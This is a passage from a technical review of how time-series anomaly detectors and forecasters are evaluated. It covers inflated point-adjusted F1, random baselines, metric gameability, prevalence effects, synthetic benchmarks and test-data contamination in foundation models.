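| 500 of 1 point | 2% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50 of 10 points | 18% | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 5 of 100 points | 87% | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 1 of 500 points | over 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.84 |

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed both in theory and in experiments that adjusting F1 scores can inflate results. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), random scores in those experiments got a higher adjusted F1 than the leading methods on most of the benchmark datasets, but the lowest F1 without adjustment.

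Kim and colleagues also found that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods under ordinary scoring, without the adjustment. This can happen because, if an untrained autoencoder outputs values near zero, its reconstruction error is about as large as the reading itself, which makes it a crude detector of large readings.

### Simple baselines against deep detectors

*Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared seven published detectors, six of them based on deep learning, with random scores and several simple methods. One simple method scores a reading by its overall size, and another, principal component analysis (PCA), scores it by how badly it fits the main patterns across the sensors. The table shows F1 with and without point adjustment for SWaT, the related water-distribution dataset WADI (with all 127 sensors), and the server collection SMD. GDN is a graph neural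 network that forecasts each sensor from the others, and TranAD is built on transformers, the type of network behind language models.

| Method | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, plain | WADI, adjusted | WADI, plain | SMD, adjusted | SMD, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.080 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.560 | 0.209 | 0.923 | 0.426 |
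| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 | 0.929 | 0.526 |
| TranAD | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.671 | 0.340 | 0.827 | 0.457 |
| Size of the reading | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.353 | 0.281 | 0.799 | 0.404 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 | 0.921 | 0.572 |

With adjustment, random scores ranked first on SWaT and WADI. SWaT is especially vulnerable because one of its attacks lasts ten hours and covers at least 3,000 readings in this version of the data. A program that flags one reading in a thousand at random would flag at least one of 3,000 readings about 95% of the time.

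Without adjustment, PCA had the best F1 on all three datasets. It also came first on a score based on whole stretches instead of single points. To find out what the deep models had learned, Sarfraz and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate each one's output. On SWaT, anything GDN and TranAD had learned beyond a linear function made almost no difference to their scores. The imitation of GDN scored 0.808 against the original's 0.810, and the imitation of TranAD scored 0.800 against 0.799.

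The study also shows how much an injected anomaly's length affects adjusted F1. Four of its series, all from the UCR archive, are blood-pressure records with one artificial anomaly each. Random scores had an adjusted F1 of 0.89 and 0.94 in the two series with anomalies of 102 and 111 points, and 0.49 and 0.15 in the two with anomalies of 10 and 12 points. With one short anomaly and only five random runs, luck makes a big difference. The plain F1 of random scores was at most 0.04 on all four series.

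The evidence that PCA beats the best deep detector is weaker than the evidence that point adjustment fails. The researchers tested each method with two ways of rescaling the errors and with no rescaling, then reported its best result. On SWaT, PCA's F1 ranged from 0.756 to 0.833 depending on this choice, and GDN's ranged from 0.685 to 0.810. Both ranges are wider than the final gap of 0.023 between the two methods, so it is safer to conclude that the deep detectors showed no clear advantage. The researchers also consider SWaT too flawed to keep using as a benchmark.

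### The case for one alarm per incident

Point adjustment has a sensible origin. *Merlion* (2021), which describes a time-series software library, argues that point-by-point scores don't measure what operators care about, because anomalies almost always last for a while. If a pump fails for an hour, one alarm is enough to get someone to check it, and the score shouldn't penalize a detector for raising no alarm during the other 59 minutes. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports adjusted F1 for a similar reason, alongside two stricter scores.

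The example with five anomalies supports the operators' view. A careful detector that raises exactly three alarms, each at the first point of a different anomaly, would have a plain F1 of 0.01, below the random program's 0.03. But point adjustment doesn't solve the problem. It gives the careful detector 0.75 and the random program 0.77, even though the random program's operator would have to deal with 190 false alarms to find four or five incidents.

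Several alternatives still count an anomaly as detected after one alarm. *Merlion* includes a rule that counts one correct detection per anomaly, whatever its length. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score, which combines the share of anomalies hit with the share of flagged points that are anomalous. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports the usual adjusted F1 but adds a version in which the first alarm must come within five time steps of the anomaly's start. Kim and colleagues propose PA%K, which applies the adjustment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of the anomalous stretch.

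| Scoring rule | Random program | Three accurate alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain F1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Point adjustment | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Point adjustment, alarm within five points | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| One correct detection per anomaly | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Composite F-score | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| PA%K with K = 20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

An operator who needs one alarm per incident has good reason to reject plain F1, but not to use point adjustment, because the middle rules serve that need far better. PA%K also stops the random program from scoring well, but it gives no extra credit for one well-timed alarm, so it suits applications where the detector has to mark most of the anomaly.

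### VUS-PR

Labels are often vague about when an anomaly starts and ends, and a detector that raises an alarm slightly early may have found the right event. VUS-PR, the main score in TSB-AD, allows for this by adding a buffer on each side of every labelled anomaly. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, describe the calculation:

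1. Choose a buffer length b. A flagged point at distance d outside the anomaly, where d is at most b, counts as partly correct, with a weight of √(1 − d/2b). With b = 20, a point 10 steps away gets 0.87 and one 20 steps away gets 0.71.
2. For every alarm threshold, calculate precision and recall with these weights. Multiply recall by the share of anomalies that the detector hit at least once.
3. Find the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.
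4. Repeat for every buffer length from zero to a maximum, L, and average the areas.

The metric doesn't require choosing a single threshold, but its results still depend on the maximum buffer length, L. On the TSB-AD series, random scores averaged 0.03 with no buffer and 0.16 with L = 128, because a longer buffer makes more of the series count as anomalous. The ranking of 32 detectors also changed with L. The fine-tuned MOMENT rose from 13th with L = 2 to first with L = 128, while TimesFM dropped from first to fifth. Long buffers favour detectors whose scores rise over a broad region around the anomaly.

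Sylligardos and colleagues, some of whom helped develop VUS, propose AutoVUS, a version that chooses a buffer for each anomaly and subtracts the score expected by chance. Under AutoVUS, random scores average 0.04 even with L = 128.

### A stress test of the replacements

Most of the evidence that newer metrics resist random scores came from the people who proposed them. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) independently tested eleven replacements for point adjustment on the 250 series of the UCR archive and on five other collections. The tests used fake detectors that produced random noise, random walks (curves that drift up and down by chance), regular spikes and other outputs unrelated to the anomalies. Lyu called a metric "gameable" if, on at least a quarter of the series, the fake score reached at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors.

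No replacement failed when the fake detector had only one attempt, but the results changed when Lyu allowed several attempts and kept the best. The table gives the share of UCR series on which the fakes succeeded. Affiliation F1 is based on how close in time the alarms are to the anomalies, and VUS-ROC is like VUS-PR but uses the ROC curve.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
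| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| ROC-AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| AUPRC | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Affiliation F1 became gameable with three attempts, and the ROC-based metrics with 9 to 11. A typical random score already gets an Affiliation F1 of 0.68. ROC-AUC is gameable because a typical UCR series has one anomaly that covers 0.34% of its points, and a random walk may happen to be high or low throughout that short stretch. After ten tries, one walk has probably been high there. Having the whole anomaly within the top 10% of scores guarantees a ROC-AUC of at least 0.90, but flagging that top 10% gives a precision of only 3.4%, so AUPRC stays low.

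The pattern was similar on most of the other collections, with two exceptions. On the server data, real detectors scored so well that the fakes rarely came close on most metrics. On the Numenta data, even VUS-PR and PA%K reached the 25% limit with 41 attempts. Range-AUC-PR, a metric based on precision and recall, also crossed the limit on the UCR series, but only where the real detectors scored badly too.

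Choosing the best attempt separately for each series is an extreme test. A researcher who picks the best of ten random seeds for a whole benchmark gains much less, because good and bad luck on individual series mostly cancel out. But some studies do choose the best result for each series. Wenig and colleagues did so when they gave single-channel detectors more attempts than multichannel ones. Lyu's results suggest that the single-channel detectors' advantage in ROC-AUC is more suspect than their advantage in AUPRC.

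*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* compares the average scores of four real detectors with those of random ones. The real detectors averaged 0.84 against 0.43 for the random ones with point adjustment, 0.84 against 0.59 on affiliation F1, and 0.67 against 0.06 on VUS-PR. On Numenta's metric, which favours early alarms, the averages were almost identical, at 0.297 and 0.293.

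A metric can resist random scores and still be wrong for some purposes. Even among the metrics Lyu recommends, the choice of metric changed which of the six real detectors ranked first on 63% of the series.

### Thresholds and stopping points chosen with test labels

Many time-series papers report the best F1 found by trying every alarm threshold on the test data. An operator can't choose a threshold this way because the correct labels aren't available in advance. The reported score is therefore an upper limit, which the detector reaches only with a perfectly chosen threshold.

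Flagging every point gives even a useless detector a minimum F1 that depends on the anomaly rate. If a share π of the points is anomalous, precision is π and recall is 1, so F1 = 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.10 at an anomaly rate of 5%, 0.22 at 12.2% and 0.67 at 50%. On SWaT, where the anomaly rate is 12.2% according to Sarfraz and colleagues, random scores had a plain F1 of 0.218. MERLIN, a published detector for single-channel series, had a plain F1 within 0.001 of that, but its F1 after point adjustment was 0.934.

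Sarfraz and colleagues used the test labels to choose thresholds too, so that their results would be comparable with earlier papers, but they said they were not happy about it and also reported AUPRC. They seem to have chosen the threshold for their random baseline the same way. They describe this baseline as flagging each point with probability 0.5, but it would then flag half of the normal points in SWaT, and its adjusted F1 could not exceed 0.36. The reported 0.963 requires far fewer alarms, which could result from giving each point a random score and then picking the best threshold.

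Stopping a network's training when its test score peaks has a similar effect. Suppose the score varies randomly around 0.80 from one pass through the data to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the best of 20 passes will average about 0.84, even though the network has not improved. In practice, neighbouring passes tend to give similar scores, so the gain is usually smaller. But many published comparisons rank methods by differences of less than 0.04.

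The usual way to avoid setting a threshold directly on test labels is to use a separate validation set. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) chose each model's threshold on validation data and then applied it unchanged to the test data. This approach still requires labelled anomalies. On a synthetic benchmark, the validation and test anomalies usually come from the same injection method, so the threshold may work better on those anomalies than on real faults.

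### The same detector at a lower prevalence

Suppose a detector finds 90% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal items. If the prevalence is π, then

precision = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

The table applies this to 100,000 items.

| Prevalence | Anomalies found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% | 0.86 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% | 0.63 |
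| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

The detector separates anomalies from normal items equally well in every row, and its ROC-AUC would be the same. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, about 55 of every 56 alarms are false. To regain 49% precision, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A builder who injects anomalies into 5% of the data to get more test cases therefore also makes precision, F1 and AUPRC much higher than they would be in an application where anomalies are rarer.

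### Rare anomalies in graphs

In *GAD in the Wild*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine graph detectors at lower prevalences. They started with a Twitter graph in which 6.66% of users had spread misinformation about COVID-19, a PubMed citation graph with 3.04% anomalies, and a credit-card graph with 22.12%. They then made versions with 0.5% and 0.1% anomalies. Each cell in the table gives the results at the original prevalence, 0.5% and 0.1%, when the team randomly chose which anomalies to keep. GCNAE is a basic graph autoencoder, and AHFAN and HUGE-GAD are newer detectors.

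| Detector and graph | ROC-AUC | AUPRC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCNAE, Twitter | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.283 / 0.033 / 0.007 | 29% / 0.8% / 0% |
| DOMINANT, Twitter | 0.70 / 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.105 / 0.009 / 0.002 | 12% / 1.3% / 0% |
| AHFAN, Twitter | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.806 | 100% / 99% / 46% |
| DOMINANT, PubMed | 0.81 / 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.102 / 0.021 / 0.007 | 9% / 3% / 0% |
| HUGE-GAD, PubMed | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.551 / 0.263 / 0.077 | 77% / 89% / 84% |

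In many cases ROC-AUC held steady or rose while AUPRC collapsed and recall fell to zero. For GCNAE on Twitter, AUPRC fell because anomalies were rarer, not because the detector got worse, though the result is just as bad for an operator. Its AUPRC was about four times the chance level at the original prevalence and nearly seven times at 0.1%, so it ranked the anomalies at least as well as before. These figures don't support Zhou and colleagues' view that detectors learn to treat very rare anomalies as normal.

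Recall also depends on how many nodes a detector flags. At an anomaly rate of 0.1%, PubMed has only 19 anomalies. HUGE-GAD found 16 of them, a recall of 84%, but with an AUPRC of 0.077 it must have flagged at least 90 nodes to do so.

The rare-anomaly graphs are partly synthetic. To lower the prevalence, the team relabelled most of the anomalies as normal and replaced their attributes with the average of their normal neighbours (or of all normal nodes, if they had no normal neighbours). These edits could also affect the scores in other ways, although the team says that they change only the prevalence. The 0.1% version of the Twitter graph contains about 3,100 edited nodes, more than 60 for each remaining anomaly. Their unusually average attributes could make them easy to recognise as normal, which may explain why some ROC-AUC values rose. They also keep the links they had as anomalies, which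 could cause false alarms.

Which anomalies the team kept sometimes mattered far more than how many they kept. On PubMed at a 0.1% anomaly rate, GCNAE had a ROC-AUC of 0.03 when they kept anomalies from the largest cluster of similar attributes and 0.99 when they kept those from the smallest.

Some evidence comes from DGraph, a graph that needed no such editing and in which about 0.4% of accounts are confirmed anomalies. Four of the nine detectors ran out of memory on it, and none of the other five had a recall above 0.4%. Their ROC-AUC was also poor, at 0.45 to 0.64, so rarity is not the only reason they failed.

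Another experiment in the study seems to have a label leak. Zhou and colleagues deleted some attributes and filled the gaps with averages calculated separately for normal and anomalous nodes, so the filled-in values carry information about the labels. On the credit-card graph, AHFAN's ROC-AUC rose from 0.76 with complete data to 0.99 with half of the attributes missing. The researchers suggest that the missing attributes led the detector to make better use of the links, but it may instead have learned to recognise the averages.

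## Do forecasting models have the same problem?

A forecast can be checked against the values that are later recorded, so nobody has to decide which readings were anomalous. Recorded test data is therefore plentiful, and most forecasting benchmarks use it. Simulated series can still mislead, but the clearest cases of illusory progress in forecasting come from recorded data. In those cases, weak baselines and a narrow choice of datasets made new models look better than they were.

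### How researchers test forecasters

Researchers split each series in time, train the model on the earlier part and have it predict the next H values, where H is the horizon. They can then move the starting point forward and repeat the test, which is called a rolling test. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes rolling tests as best practice for a single series. Tests of large pre-trained models typically cover many series but split each one only once.

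The simplest error measures average the absolute or squared differences between forecast and outcome. To make series with different units comparable, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average absolute error by the typical change in the training data:

MASE = mean |actual − forecast| over the horizon / mean |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the training period

Here m is the length of a season, such as 12 for monthly data. The denominator is the average error, over the training period, of a seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. A MASE below 1 means that the model's average error is smaller than the seasonal-naive forecast's. Some researchers set m to 1, so that the denominator is the average change between consecutive readings.

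A low MASE does not guarantee a useful forecast. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested Chronos, a family of pre-trained forecasters, on daily rainfall. About 73% of the days were dry. Always forecasting no rain gave an average MASE of 0.6398. The Chronos model with 46 million parameters got the same score because its median forecast was zero on most days.

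The recorded outcome can also be wrong or provisional. Sensors fail, and statistical offices revise economic figures months after publishing them. A model trained on the revised figures has information that forecasters did not have at the time.

Cleaning the data solves some of these problems, but it can also make a benchmark less like live use. To build the TIME benchmark, Qiao, Pan and colleagues flagged series of pure noise for removal and replaced extreme readings with the preceding value (*It's TIME*, 2026). Dropping pure noise is sensible because no model can forecast it. The cut-off for extreme readings was nine times the local interquartile range, wide enough to keep most genuine spikes. But a forecasting model in live use has to handle every reading the sensor sends, including the extreme ones.

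### What a simulated series leaves out

A simulated series is usually the sum of a trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and random noise, which suits models that assume these same parts. *SynTSBench*, a collection of simulated tests by Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), shows this effect clearly. It includes three series generated by ARMA processes, in which each value depends on earlier values and earlier random shocks. ARIMA, a classical model from the same family, forecast all three best, beating all 15 deep-learning-era models on each.

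Simple simulations also tend to leave out regime changes, outside events such as a strike or a pandemic, and data revisions. Suppose a shop's monthly sales follow 100 + 10 sin(2πt/12), so they range from 90 to 110 over the year. The training data ends as sales pass 100 on the way up, and the task is to forecast the next six months. A new branch may add 20 to monthly sales, starting in either the last training month or the first forecast month. The table gives the mean absolute error of three forecasting rules.

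| Rule | No shift | Shift in the last training month | Shift just after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last year's values | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Repeat the latest value | 6.2 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| Last year's values plus the latest year-on-year change | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On the plain wave, repeating last year's values gives a perfect forecast, while repeating the latest value gives a poor one. If a shift occurs in the last training month, repeating the latest value becomes the better of the two. The third rule handles that shift because it adds the 20 to last year's values. If the shift comes later, none of the rules can predict it from past sales.

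Noise makes the plain wave an even worse test. With independent random noise in each month, the third rule has twice the mean squared error of the first on a series without shifts, because it uses two extra noisy readings. A benchmark of regular waves would therefore rank the third rule below the first, even though only the third can adapt to shifts.

*SynTSBench* does include shifts in level and trend, but Tan and colleagues put them only in the first 80% of each series and kept the test period free of them. The results show how well models cope with disturbances in their training data, but not how they respond to new ones.

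### The same forecasters on simulated and recorded data

Tan and colleagues also ran 13 of their forecasters on eight popular recorded datasets, covering electricity, traffic, weather and exchange rates. The next table compares ranks by mean squared error on a sum of ten sine waves, on 16 more realistic simulations (including share prices, web traffic and an epidemic) and on the recorded data. DLinear is a simple linear model, and the others are neural networks.

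| Forecaster | Ten sine waves | Realistic simulations | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TexFilter | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| TimeMixer | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| PaiFilter | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PatchTST | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| TimesNet | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| DLinear | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| TSMixer | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Autoformer | 13 | 13 | 12 |

DLinear had the lowest error on seven of the ten periodic signals, but ranked tenth of the 13 forecasters on recorded data. Across all 13, the rank correlation with the recorded results is 0.30 for the ten sine waves and 0.85 for the realistic simulations. The realistic simulations as a group therefore support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark reliably predicts performance on real data, but the simple signals do not.

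Even for the realistic simulations, the match in the top three is partly luck. The best six forecasters on recorded data were within 2.5% of one another, so a different choice of datasets could easily have reordered them. The comparison is more reliable for separating good forecasters from poor ones than for identifying the best one.

A less favourable result comes from forecasting with text, where the model receives a written description along with the numbers. In the CiK benchmark, the descriptions are synthetic and very specific, and its makers used them to write code that edits the series. The text therefore comes close to stating how to produce the correct answer. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) compares three methods on CiK and on TimesX, a benchmark with real series and real text, and reports that conclusions from CiK did not hold on TimesX. It still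 recommends using both kinds of benchmark.

The evidence is weaker for forecasters than for anomaly detectors. Few studies compare the same forecasters on simulated and recorded series in this way, and none of those studies isolates a specific leak as the graph experiments did.

### The dispute over long-horizon forecasting

Around 2021, researchers began to adapt transformers to forecast hundreds of steps ahead, and each new model seemed to improve on the last. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) suspected that the baselines were too weak. The transformers predicted the whole horizon at once, but the older methods they were compared with predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in, so their errors accumulated.

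Zeng and colleagues therefore compared five transformers with very simple models that also predict the whole horizon at once, using nine recorded datasets. In the simple models, each forecast value is a weighted sum of past values. One of them, DLinear, first separates a smoothed trend from the rest of the series and fits one set of weights to each part. The table gives mean squared errors on four of the datasets at a horizon of 96 steps. FEDformer was the strongest transformer overall, and Informer was an influential early one.

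| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Informer | Repeat the latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |

The linear models' errors were often 20–50% lower than FEDformer's, although they were almost the same on one electricity-transformer temperature dataset. On exchange rates, repeating the latest value beat every transformer model. These baselines served the same purpose as the one-line rule on the Yahoo data, but the comparison was fairer because the linear models had to learn their weights from training data.

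PatchTST, a 2023 transformer that reads a series in short segments, later beat DLinear in most of its developers' tests, and more apparent winners followed. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tested whether any of five leading models really came out ahead. They trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 recorded datasets. For each model, they tried up to 40 settings per task, then ran the final version with three random seeds.

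| Model | Share of tests won in its own paper | Average rank in the new comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50% | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 88% | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 81% | 3.00 |
| iTransformer | 33% | 2.93 |
| TimeXer | 86% | 2.93 |

With five models, an average rank of 3 is what chance would give. (The figures are for mean squared error, and the papers counted wins in different ways. iTransformer's share rises to 71% if four similar datasets count as one.)

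A small change in the tests could produce a different winner. iTransformer seemed clearly best by average error, at 0.57 compared with 0.71 to 0.80 for DLinear, PatchTST and TimeXer. Almost all of its lead came from one dataset of brain signals. Without that dataset, all four models scored between 0.48 and 0.51. On a group of six datasets, three different models won depending on which of the four usual forecast horizons was left out.

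Tuning also affected the results. DLinear's error on the weather data fell by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168, after a proper hyperparameter search. Some later papers had given every model only 96 past values to keep the comparison fair, although DLinear's developers had warned that it needs a longer history.

Brigato and colleagues then built a sixth model, iPatch, by combining ideas from two of the others. It had the best average rank, which many papers would have presented as a new state of the art. But a Friedman test, which checks whether ranks differ more than chance would explain, found no significant difference among the six models (p = 0.95). iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets (p ≈ 0.05), but among 15 pairs of models, one such result could easily arise by chance.

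The test result means that the reported string of clear winners has little support. It does not prove that the models are equally good, since a test on 14 datasets can detect only fairly consistent differences. The final version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 networks and reaches the same conclusion.

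Meyer and colleagues cite Roque and colleagues (2025), who showed that by choosing which four datasets to test on, someone could make 46% of the models they compared look like the best. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that researchers now treat small gains on a fixed set of datasets and horizons as the goal itself. The dispute about complexity also continues. *ReNF* reports that a simple neural network with improved training beats recent complex models on nearly all the usual benchmarks.

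### Forecasters trained on synthetic series

A time-series foundation model trains once on a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training. Public recorded series are scarce compared with text, and *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes synthetic series as a core part of the leading models' training data. Chronos, for example, trained partly on random curves drawn from Gaussian processes, which let a designer specify features such as smoothness or a repeating pattern.

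The test data needs to be real, as it does for image detectors that train on artificial defects. Several experiments found that training on synthetic series improved forecasts of recorded ones. In *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025), adding synthetic series to the training data of a network called N-BEATS lowered its error by 7%, from 0.116 to 0.108, on a measure that scores the whole range of predicted outcomes. Other models improved by similar amounts, although the full training collection had 1.58 billion series.

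The right amount of synthetic training data seems to depend on the model. *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) compares mixtures of recorded and synthetic data on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 23 test datasets from seven fields. A small version of Moirai, another foundation model, did better when trained on 75% recorded and 25% synthetic data than on recorded data alone. The best ratio differed between architectures, fields and forecast horizons.

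Recorded training data may not even be necessary. *Chronos-2* (2025) trained one version of its model entirely on synthetic series, and that version scored only slightly below the main model on GIFT-Eval and on another collection of test datasets.

Results for these models are much less consistent on simulated test series. Tan and colleagues tested three of them on simulated series without further training. On trends, Chronos had a mean squared error of 0.0002, compared with 0.93 for Moirai and 31 for TimeMoE. On periodic signals, TimeMoE had the lowest error at 0.06, compared with 0.53 for Chronos and 1.35 for Moirai. A benchmark designer could therefore change which model ranks first by choosing trends or periodic signals.

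Chronos did best on the more complex simulations. Tan and colleagues attribute this to its training on Gaussian-process series, but they did not test the explanation by retraining the model. If they are right, part of its lead may come from similarities between the simulated training and test series, the same kind of match that favours some anomaly detectors.

### Test data that a model has already seen

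Foundation models can also score well because they were trained on the test data, a problem unrelated to simulation. They train on public archives, and benchmark designers take their test series from the same archives.

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published models and found 401 datasets, only 6% of which had never appeared in any model's training data. Australian electricity demand, for instance, was training data for Lag-Llama and Timer but supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Overlaps are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. One archive contains the electricity data again under another name, with all the values divided by 1,000.

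Overlap can also be indirect. German and American shares moved in roughly the same way during the 2020 pandemic crash, so a model trained on the German index from those weeks may "forecast" the American crash even if its training data did not include the American index.

It is difficult to measure how much this helps. Test scores on data recorded after the model's release may differ from scores on older data simply because the newer data is easier. Yang and colleagues found this with rainfall. For one Chronos model, the difference in scores between the two periods was about twice as large as the difference between gauges inside and outside the training data.

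They therefore compared Chronos's forecasts for gauges inside and outside its training data over the same years. They used 299 stretches of daily rainfall that matched Chronos's released training files value by value, and 300 from gauges outside the files, typically 39 km from the nearest gauge inside them. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training data. After adjusting for how hard each stretch was to forecast, the researchers calculated that having seen the data could have lowered Chronos's error by at most about 5–6%, on the measure it minimises in training.

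That limit applies to one family of models and one kind of data, and it depends on the adjustment being right. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more. It also didn't measure how much Chronos gained from seeing the same storms at nearby gauges, because both groups shared that benefit.

A second experiment suggests why the advantage was small. Yang and colleagues trained six existing models further on data that contained a known number of copies of certain series. It took between 8 and 80 exact copies to detectably improve a model's forecasts, and one version of Moirai showed no effect after 320. In Chronos's original training, each day of the rainfall records appeared only about once without being blended with other series. But TimesFM also improved on series after training on altered or blended versions of them, so removing exact copies from its training data might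 not be enough.

Effects were larger in other tests. According to Yang and colleagues, GIFT-Eval compared the original Moirai with a version retrained without the training portions of the benchmark's datasets. The original, which had been trained on them, did better on most of the affected datasets, especially at longer horizons. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer with and without correlated series from the test period, and its error changed by about 12% on average.

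TIME tries to avoid the problem by using 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. It is also meant to be a harder test, because improvements on GIFT-Eval had slowed. Its datasets will stay unseen only until someone adds them to a training collection. Live forecasting competitions avoid this limit because the answers don't exist when the forecasts are due.

Training only on synthetic data prevents a model from memorizing recorded test series, so memorization cannot explain why the synthetic-only version of Chronos-2 performed almost as well as the main model. A model's developers could still have adjusted the simulator after seeing benchmark scores.

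## When does synthetic data give reliable results?

Researchers could tell that synthetic training series helped forecasters because they tested the forecasters on recorded data. Anomaly detectors can benefit in the same way. Synthetic data has four main uses in anomaly detection, each with its own requirements.

| Use | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Training a detector | The trained detector works on real anomalies. The synthetic ones need not look real. |
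| Choosing among detectors | The candidates rank in roughly the same order on synthetic and real anomalies. |
| Testing one ability | The anomaly has the intended property, and nothing else gives it away. |
| Estimating performance in use | The normal data and the kinds, severity and frequency of anomalies all match the application. |

Flaws in the generator are also easier to detect when synthetic data is used for training than when it is used for testing. Flawed training data makes a detector worse on real anomalies, which a test on real data reveals. Flawed test data can raise scores, so researchers have less reason to look for the flaw.

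### How random points help a classifier

A classifier trained on normal data and a few labelled anomalies may classify anomalies unlike the labelled ones as normal. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* analyses the simple remedy of adding points drawn at random from the whole range of the data and labelling them as anomalies.

Let h₁(x) be the density of normal data and h₂(x) the density of the training anomalies. The ideal classifier accepts x as normal if h₁(x)/h₂(x) ≥ ρ, where ρ sets the balance between false alarms and missed anomalies. Suppose the data are blood-pressure readings, rescaled from 0 to 1, and the training anomalies are all high readings. At a very low reading, h₁ might be 0.01 and h₂ 0.0001. The ratio is 100, so with ρ = 1 the classifier accepts the reading as normal, although healthy people rarely have one that low.

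If random points, which have a density of 1 everywhere, make up half of the training anomalies, h₂ at the low reading becomes 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.5. The ratio falls to 0.02, so the classifier rejects the reading. A common reading with h₁ = 3 and an original h₂ of 0.1 stays normal, because its ratio falls only from 30 to 5.5.

If all the training anomalies are random points, h₂ is 1 everywhere and the rule becomes h₁(x) ≥ ρ. This is a cut-off on the density of normal data, the same idea that defines an anomaly. The random points therefore don't have to resemble real anomalies.

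Random points can also make the classifier easier to learn. Where normal data and labelled anomalies touch without overlapping, the ideal output jumps from 1 to −1, which no continuous function can approximate closely. Adding random points smooths out the jump. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the gap between a neural network's error and the lowest possible error then shrinks at roughly the rate n^(−α(q+1)/(d+α(q+2))), where n is the smallest of the three sample sizes (normal, labelled and random), d is the number of features, α measures smoothness and q measures how few items lie near the boundary. With α = q = 1, doubling n lowers the bound on this gap by about 24% for two features but by only 0.1% for 1,024.

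In experiments on five datasets, random points improved a plain classifier's AUPRC on 19 of 24 kinds of anomaly missing from its training data, and on 5 of 7 kinds it had trained on. The table shows the results on the NSL-KDD network attacks, where privilege escalation was the only attack in the training data.

| Random points per real training item | Denial of service | Probing | Remote access | Privilege escalation |
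|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Chance level | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

One random point per thousand real items brought most of the gain. Adding more random points steadily weakened detection of the known attack, because they diluted the labelled examples.

The attacks in NSL-KDD were staged, and results on the medical datasets are less clear. On thyroid records, adding random points raised the score for an unseen condition from 0.57 to 0.82, but the score without them varied enormously between runs. On heart-rhythm records, the score hardly changed. Gains were most frequent on MVTec AD images with 1,024 features each, where the mathematical guarantee is so weak that it is almost meaningless, so the theory does not fully explain why the method works.

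### A detector trained on synthetic series
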